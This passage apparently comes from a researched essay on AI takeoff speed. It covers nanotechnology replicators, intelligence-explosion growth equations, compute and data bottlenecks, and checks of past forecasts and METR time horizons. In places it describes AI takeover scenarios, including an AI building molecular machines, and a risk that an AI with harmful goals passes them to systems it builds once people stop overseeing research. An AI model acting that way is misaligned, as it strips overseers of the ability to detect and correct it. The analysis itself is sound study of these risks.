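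Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks information about the research may have ended up in the model's training data or, more plausibly, people may have guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The Irish Times also reports a denial from Anthropic. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

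Claude's 21 hours aren't directly comparable to the Copenhagen group's four years, because the group did much more in those years than search a database. Claude also had a head start if either of Mestre's explanations is right. Anthropic's comparison of 21 hours with weeks or months is fairer because it covers the same task, but it is still the company's estimate.

After the search, the work slowed to human speed because people did all the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no independent scientists had reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. Scripps News quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London as saying that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Anthropic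 says it is working on hardware that would let AI agents operate laboratory equipment safely. Such hardware could remove some of the delay but would not speed up the chemistry.

### More code, few extra releases

Software development doesn't depend on slow chemical reactions, so faster work might lead directly to more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They compared each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similar programmer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

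| What the programmers produced | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, so the first row exaggerates the loss. Even so, a 180 percent rise in commits led to only 30 percent more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

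Demirer and colleagues blame the people in the later stages, who still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. This number describes how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, it can't make up for it at all, and at one or above, output can grow without limit even if only one input grows. If both inputs count equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

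Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's output, H is human effort, and Y is the finished product. All three start at 1. If A grows without limit while H stays the same, Y rises only to about 1.26. An infinite supply of code would produce 26 percent more software at that stage.

The study covers mostly public projects and has no direct measure of quality. The bottleneck it describes may also be temporary, since future AI systems could review code and manage releases as well. An AI can't take over a chemical reaction or the delivery of a machine part in the same way, so the physical stages of nanotechnology would probably be harder to speed up than the human stages of software development.

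### How tools build better tools

Engineers have long used tools to make better tools. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut accurate screws, which then went into more accurate lathes. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario relies on this process, called bootstrapping. In his scenario, the designed proteins form a crude machine in a beaker. The machine receives instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds its own successor.

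Bootstrapping could make the later rounds of research much faster than the first. Suppose the first generation of molecular tools takes a year and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years,

however many generations there are. Half of that time goes to the first generation, which has to come from ordinary laboratories with ordinary delivery times. If every generation took a year instead, ten generations would take ten years.

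Molecular tools would be small and quick, so they could shorten the time it takes to build the next set of tools. They would do less to help engineers work out why a new design fails. Chipmakers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one, yet they still take two or three years to develop a new generation of manufacturing. Training also slows AI research, since a large model takes weeks or months to train.

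For stiff tools, nobody has completed even the first generation.

### Drexler's replicator

A machine that can copy itself solves the problem of quantity. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined an assembler made of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms a second. It copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy does the same, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours are 36,000 seconds, which is enough for 36 doublings:

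2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

If the atoms are carbon, these 69 billion machines weigh about 1.4 milligrams, less than a grain of rice. Drexler calculated that if the machines kept doubling, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but he added that they would run out of chemicals long before that.

Energy would also become a problem early on. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas, who later co-founded the Nanofactory Collaboration, examined the worst case, "ecophagy", in which machines eat the living world. He assumed building a kilogram of replicators would take about 100 megajoules. At Drexler's speed, each kilogram would need that much every 1,000 seconds, which is 100 kilowatts. A ton would need 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Less than three hours later, after ten more doublings, the replicators would need about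 100 gigawatts, the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors.

Much of this energy would turn into heat. A hundred kilowatts can bring a litre of cold water to the boil in about four seconds, so a kilogram of replicators would need very good cooling or have to work more slowly. Freitas used the heat to estimate how quickly people would notice an outbreak. Replicators that warmed the planet by about 4 °C would take around 20 months to consume the living world, and faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect.

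Raw material is another limit. A replicator designed to use purified chemicals couldn't use grass instead, and one that needed a rare element would stop copying itself when that element ran out, even if there were plenty of carbon around.

Replication can still be fast when many copies fail, but not when nearly all do. If half of all copies fail and the working machines never wear out, their number grows by a factor of 1.5 each cycle instead of 2. There are only about 2.2 million after ten hours, but they still reach 69 billion in 17 hours. If only one copy in a thousand works, reaching 69 billion takes more than nine months, and nearly all the material becomes scrap.

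Drexler later moved away from free-living replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that large-scale manufacturing doesn't require them. The machinery could sit in a fixed factory that takes in prepared chemicals, electricity and instructions. Such a factory could build the parts for a second factory but could not move about, feed itself or evolve. They thought a dangerous replicator would be difficult to build and that there would be little reason to build one, and they were more worried about weapons.

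Fixed factories remove much of the danger of an accident but can still multiply quickly. If each factory could build another in a day, one would become about a thousand in ten days, as long as somebody supplied the power and chemicals. All these figures start from a machine that already works, so they are no guide to how long it would take to invent one.

### Growth without assemblers

An industry of ordinary machines can also build more of itself. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and factories build robots that build more factories. They estimate that with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, such an industry could double about once a year.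 Nanotechnology comes last, with machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

Ten doublings multiply anything about a thousandfold, which makes the stages easy to compare:

| What doubles | Time for one doubling | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's replicator | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Gut bacteria in rich broth | 20 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Davidson and Hadshar's nanotechnology | days or weeks | one to several months |
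| Davidson and Hadshar's robot industry | about a year | about ten years |

Drexler's figure is close to that of bacteria, so it isn't absurd for a molecular machine. But bacteria are soft and have had billions of years to evolve. Davidson and Hadshar also base their slower figure for nanotechnology partly on living things, and partly on how production has become cheaper with experience. Their figure for robots is the safest in the table because robots need no new physics or chemistry, although nobody has built a factory that runs and copies itself without people.

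A robot industry that doubles every year would be extremely fast by historical standards, since the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. It would still be far too slow for a machine to overtake everyone in a week. The industry's owner could use it to build thousands of clean rooms and microscopes to search for the first assembler, but each experiment would take as long as before.

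## How automated AI research could speed itself up

A machine that could plan thousands of experiments and run a robot industry would have to be far more capable than the AI systems of 2026. Step 5 of the argument is that such a machine would arrive suddenly. The usual reason for expecting this is a feedback loop in which AI does AI research, better AI makes the research workforce larger and more skilled, and that workforce produces still better AI.

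Many technologies help a little with their own improvement. Engineers use faster chips to run better design tools, for example, which speeds up some of the work of designing the next chips, but people still do the rest. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it could do much more of the work. If AI did every task in AI research, each improvement would speed up the whole process. They estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would make the AI workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

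### Three loops with different delays

The feedback loop can run through software, chips or industry as a whole. A company can use a software improvement in its own research almost as soon as it is finished, but better chips depend on factories that take years to build and equip. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that an AI could take seconds to improve its own scaffold, the ordinary program that gives a model its tools and instructions. A better method for the main stage of training takes months to bring benefits, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The robot industry that Davidson and Hadshar describe would double about once a year.

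Most recent work is therefore about a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the stock of computers stays the same and only the software improves. This assumption simplifies the calculation but leaves out growth in the stock itself. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

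### Yudkowsky's three cases

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He described three cases using k, the symbol in reactor physics for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to.

If k is well below 1, self-improvement soon stalls. Suppose w units of work produce only log₁₀(w) units of improvement, so that each further unit of improvement takes ten times as much work as the one before. A thousand units of work then produce 3 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 3 as work raises the total to only about 3.001.

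If k is slightly above 1, growth is roughly exponential, like the world economy's, and it speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson. If k is far above 1, the AI improves enormously by rewriting its software or getting hold of more existing computers, before it needs new chip factories.

Yudkowsky defended the third case, partly by pointing to human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become drastically harder to produce. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is also weak evidence about software, because engineers don't search for improvements the way natural selection does. He mainly proposed that people on every side write down their assumptions about returns as equations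 and test them against history. Economists have since started to do this.

### The equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that when A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. Let L be the amount of research labour. The pace of progress, g, is the proportional growth rate of A:

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is less than 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation of this form in 1995 to explain economic growth.

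After full automation, the researchers are themselves AI software. Doubling A doubles the number of them that the same computers can run, so L is proportional to A. The equation becomes

g = c′ × A^(λ−β),

where c′ is another constant. Since A grows at the rate g, the pace itself grows at the rate (λ − β)g, which means that

dg/dt = (λ − β) g².

Progress speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is above 1. Each time the total amount of research done so far doubles, software doubles r times. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last. If r is 1.5, software becomes 2.8 times better and the workforce 2.8 times larger, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.75, the workforce becomes only 1.7 times larger, so the next doubling takes longer.

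The table shows three cases in which λ is 1 and software starts out improving sixfold a year. The pace and the software level both start at 1.

| r | Pace after 12 months | Pace after 18 months | Software level after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 890 |

When r is below 1, progress slows but does not stop. Even at 0.75, software would be about 340 times better after ten years. At 1, the pace stays constant and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, most of the acceleration comes late. In the last row, the pace increases by a factor of 2.5 in the first year and almost quadruples in the next six months.

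Solving the equation gives the time it takes for the pace to rise tenfold:

t = 0.9 / (λ(1 − 1/r)g₀),

where g₀ is the starting pace. Sixfold yearly growth corresponds to g₀ = ln 6 ≈ 1.8, so with λ = 1 and r = 1.5 the answer is about 1.5 years. These inputs are only illustrative. About two months after that, the equation gives infinite progress, so it must stop being accurate at some point before then. Software also has to become a thousand times better before the pace is ten times faster, and the equation can't show whether that much improvement is possible. As Chan and colleagues point out, physical and computational limits must eventually push r below 1.

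Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. They assume that software doubles in the first 4.5 months, a pace that would multiply it by about 6.3 in a year. They find that the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They add up whole doublings, whereas the formula above gives 15 months. Their result is close to the illustrative answer because their lower r and higher λ roughly cancel out.

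Their λ is odd, though, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Ord describes λ as at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way. With the same r and a λ of 1, the formula gives 21 months instead of 15.

### How well anyone knows r

Chan and colleagues rely on a range from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in three areas of AI by the number of published papers. They compared the growth in that effort with how quickly software in each area had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

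The estimate for language models is 1.9, with a 90 percent range of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is about 1.3, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. The range for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill call their data flawed. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

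They tried a second method based on OpenAI's spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. Measured as continuous growth rates like g, spending on computing grew at about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, while estimates for language models put software progress at about 1.1. They guessed that computing makes up two thirds of the research input. Total input then grew at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15,

and r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. So a different measure of research effort is enough to move r from one side of the threshold to the other.

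Chan and colleagues list further problems, some of which would make the estimates too high and others too low. Software and computing power improved together, so some apparent software progress may come from larger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main stage of training. The estimates also measure how efficiently companies can train AI, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run it. Finally, economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion.

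An r above 1 is therefore plausible, but the evidence is too weak to establish it. AI companies have better data, such as how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running automated researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report this data.

### Diminishing returns

Ideas get harder to find in many fields. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. People often cite this finding as a reason to expect AI progress to slow.

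But β already accounts for this effect, and chips have a high r. Their density doubled about twenty times over the period while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r roughly 5. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's measure of effort includes equipment as well as people, so r for labour alone would be lower. Even so, progress can accelerate while each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the workforce grows fast enough.

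### Computers for experiments

Computing power may be a more serious limit. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the number of computers is fixed. Automated researchers also run on these computers, so they compete with their own experiments for computing time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues add in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that a shortage of computing power for training new models could hold back progress.

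Ho and Whitfill estimate that if computing makes up two thirds of the research input and doesn't grow, the feedback is only a third as strong, which divides r by three. Their estimate of r for language models then falls from 1.9 to 0.63, and their estimates for the other two areas also fall below 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have also made experiments and training more efficient. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments of a given size, so experiments and labour grow together.

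However, researchers may need larger experiments as their models grow. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least a hundredth the size of the largest training run. Better software then makes both larger, so the same computers can run no more experiments than before.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether more labour could make up for a shortage of computing power. In their basic model, the two were substitutes, so more of one could largely make up for a shortage of the other. When they took into account the size of the most advanced AI models, the two became complements, meaning that a shortage of either would hold back research. Data from four companies aren't enough to settle which result is right. Much depends on how well small experiments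 predict results at full size, and researchers can already make some of these predictions from very small AI models.

Even if computing power is a bottleneck, AI could speed up a great deal before reaching it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an example using the same type of formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software releases. If computing power K and labour L count equally at the start, the pace of research is

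Y = (½K^(−0.2) + ½L^(−0.2))^(−5).

If L grows without limit while K stays at 1, Y rises to 2⁵ = 32. Progress can't accelerate forever, but a year's worth would take less than two weeks. With the much lower elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found, the gain would be only 26 percent. The gain depends heavily on the elasticity, and nobody has a good estimate of it for AI research.

### Data, people and training runs

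Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is more capable than they are. Companies partly avoid these problems by training models on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems. AI research suits this method because an AI can change a training procedure and measure whether the new model does better.

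It can measure this only with tests, though, and a model can get better at tests without becoming more useful elsewhere. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods succeed in subjects where no program can reliably grade the answers.

Some research tasks may be hard to automate. By Amdahl's law, these would limit the pace of research even if AI did everything else instantly. The counterargument is that AI keeps taking over more of these tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion, though it is probably getting closer.

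The tasks people still do also give them a chance to notice when something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. An AI with harmful goals might then pass those goals on to the systems it builds. A company that automates the remaining tasks to save time may also remove one of its main safeguards.

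Long training runs also cause delays. They can take three months or more, and hiring more researchers doesn't speed up a run that has already started. At ten times today's pace, software would become twice as good about every two weeks. If every improvement had to wait for a new three-month run, each model's software would have to be nearly ninety times better than the last to keep up that pace. Companies can avoid some of the waiting by improving a model after its main training, and more efficient training can reach a given level sooner, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

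### The time around the loop

Each trip around the loop takes some time, which Ord calls the "generation time". The simple equation leaves this time out, so every improvement feeds back into research immediately and progress becomes infinite by a definite date. If every trip takes at least a day, only a finite number of trips can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Progress could then still be faster than exponential, but it could not become infinite by that date.

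For progress to become infinite, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined artificial researchers who double the speed of computers and therefore their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time grows without limit and progress never becomes infinite. In practice, the generation time probably can't fall below some minimum, because making and testing an improvement always takes some time.

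Fermi's reactor shows how much the generation time matters. According to Yudkowsky, its k was 1.0006 and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons came from slower radioactive decays, and the chain reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the fast neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI research. Its model combines the gain from each cycle, the delay before that gain feeds back into research, and the growing difficulty of further progress.

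Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could quite plausibly have several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. The growth rate then rises as AI shortens the research loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, growth levels off as AI reaches some limit, which could be well below the highest intelligence that physics allows because the available chips, algorithms or training data might hold it back.

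This offers little comfort to anyone worried about losing control. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing its course, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

Early measurements also couldn't settle whether an explosion had begun, though they could make one look more or less likely. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the pattern continues, the measure never becomes infinite.

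Ord also objects that the simple equation describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A larger A means more AI researchers, but not cleverer ones. He thinks the equation may still be useful as a lower limit, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### More workers and better workers

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, makes a similar complaint in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work each unit of computing power does on those tasks.

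An explosion requires both. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, computing power is unlimited, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10 percent. In Tadepalli's model, the most research they can produce together is

10^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people could do alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The limit is ten times if σ is 0, and about 370 times at his preferred value of 0.61. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow.

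Tadepalli therefore calculates two versions of r, and both have to be above 1. One is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour, which is 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by an AI's time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people an hour. The non-profit METR has measured how quickly this horizon grows. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. After subtracting the growth that came from larger computers, he gets an r of 3.45 for capability.

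Capability passes easily on these figures, but efficiency barely passes. Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence, and an explosion happened in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

His more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of that rate range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance may be a better guide to whether an explosion is coming than the new AI abilities that get most of the public attention.

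Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so an explosion may be less likely than his results suggest. It also treats an AI that does a task better than any human as merely more efficient at it. If superhuman judgement about which ideas to try is worth more than any number of ordinary researchers, an explosion may be more likely. The model can't describe fully automated research, because it assumes people always do some of the tasks.

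### From better software to molecular machines

Chan and colleagues name atom-by-atom manufacturing as one of the technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring forward by years or decades. They acknowledge that even AI that is superhuman at most things might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and compliance with regulation all take time. A software explosion would provide more and probably better thinking, but it would not speed up chemical reactions.

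Molecular design would benefit first, although a thousandfold improvement in AI software would not make chemistry calculations a thousand times more efficient. A large AI workforce would help mainly by inventing shortcuts like the one that let chemists run a calculation on a whole protein in 2013.

In the earlier thirty-year example, a software explosion could remove nearly all the thinking time but could shorten the 12 years of physical work only indirectly. Evidence for a software explosion is therefore good evidence for step 5 of the argument but much weaker evidence for step 4.

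Nanotechnology could also speed up AI. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI uses custom proteins to build molecular machines, as in his 2008 one, and then uses the machines to make much faster processors. This would remove the long wait for new chip factories, one of the slowest parts of the hardware loop. Like Drexler's million-fold machine, though, these processors would come too late to help invent the first molecular machines.

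## What measurements and past forecasts say about takeoff speed

People began forecasting takeoff long before anyone had data on it. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check, and researchers have started to measure how quickly AI improves and how much it helps with its own development.

### One project or many

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI project could leave everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

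Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build better tools, and he understood very early what computers would be good for. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

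Hanson also listed conditions that affect the size of a winner's lead. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks, because competitors copy the best design. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this was a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

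Eighteen years later, Hanson has a better record than Yudkowsky on competition. Several companies are close to the front, and Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from catching up with the others. Hanson's record on the technology is worse, since he thought computer copies of scanned human brains were a more likely route to advanced AI than the trained systems that companies built. Yudkowsky expected deep insights to matter more than computing power, but today's systems have needed enormous amounts of computing power.

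Conditions may be changing in ways that make Yudkowsky's forecast more likely, though. AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones, which is recursivity in his sense, and they are trying to stop leaks. In November 2026 Anthropic withheld evidence about what was speeding up its research. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could hand others "a roadmap" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

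### Christiano's four-year doubling

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a clearer test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. This view is often called "slow takeoff", but it implies that AI would affect the economy earlier than in Yudkowsky's view, where most of the change comes at the end.

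To double in four years, the world economy would have to grow by about 19 percent a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). It now grows by about 3 percent. Neither kind of doubling has happened, so nobody can score the prediction yet.

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2021, they struggled to find a near-term prediction they disagreed on. They settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the probability at less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had, so it is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, although he hadn't called it likely.

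Christiano has since become much more worried. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. If he is right, there will be no time for the four-year doubling he used to expect first.

### Davidson's gap

Tom Davidson published a model of takeoff at Open Philanthropy in 2023. He measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to the point where it could do all of it.

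The model is based on effective training compute, which is the amount of computing used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson's central guess was that doing everything would take about 10,000 times as much of it as doing 20 percent. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, crossing the gap takes

log 10,000 / log G

years. With tenfold growth this is four years, and with thirtyfold growth it is 2.7. The growth also speeds up along the way as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson's central estimate for the whole crossing was about three years.

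This forecast is also hard to score, because nobody knows whether AI has reached 20 percent. The share depends on how reliably a system must do a task for the task to count, and companies are only beginning to publish that kind of data. The model was more useful for separating how wide the gap is from how fast companies are crossing it, two questions that people often merge.

### How AI 2027 has done

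*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, is much easier to check because it describes events month by month. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Early results fell short of the scenario's forecasts. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) gave the results for GPT-5, which came out that August. One commenter noted that the scenario had called for 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of the month, while the best score was about 75. Another looked at the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, which was 25 minutes for GPT-5 but four hours on the scenario's curve for the end of 2025. He called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model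 would do eight times better that year.

He was only just right about that year. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, a few months later than forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, grading their own 2025 predictions, estimated that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The shortfall grows quickly after that because the forecast curve bends upward. By late 2026, the forecast was for tasks that take people months, whereas Naam reproduces an estimate of 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week, by Benjamin Todd of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

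AI 2027 overestimated progress on benchmarks, but it may have been too cautious about how soon AI would speed up AI research, which is the claim that matters most for takeoff. Lifland calculates that if METR's latest findings about Anthropic are right, this speedup is five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measurement in these arguments. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. METR had people with the right expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long they took. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to the results. The curve is roughly

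p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's first published horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, which makes b about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would still complete about 13 percent of tasks ten times longer than its 50 percent horizon.

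METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer raise that share so quickly. More recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months.

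By then METR was running out of long tasks. It can only estimate a model's time horizon if the model fails some tasks and succeeds at others, and the best models were failing so few that one more success or failure could change the result a lot. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Longer tasks are expensive to make, because timing a week-long task means paying several experts to work on it for a week each.

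METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR had added much longer tasks, for which human completion times are estimates, and more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

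Those results support Witkin's earlier argument in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks were too artificial to reveal much about real work. A program could score every task, no other agents interfered, and mistakes usually had minor consequences. He also objects that the human times came from a small and biased sample of METR's peers.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the speed-up that people saw in those years may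 come from the choice of tasks.

The trend is robust to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every variation he tried, but that a systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. He couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better people, which would make the human times on those tasks too short and could change the doubling time as well.

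### The capability index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, so it doesn't run out when a single test does. It assumes that a model's score on each test is about

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. With enough models and tests, Epoch can estimate all of these together.

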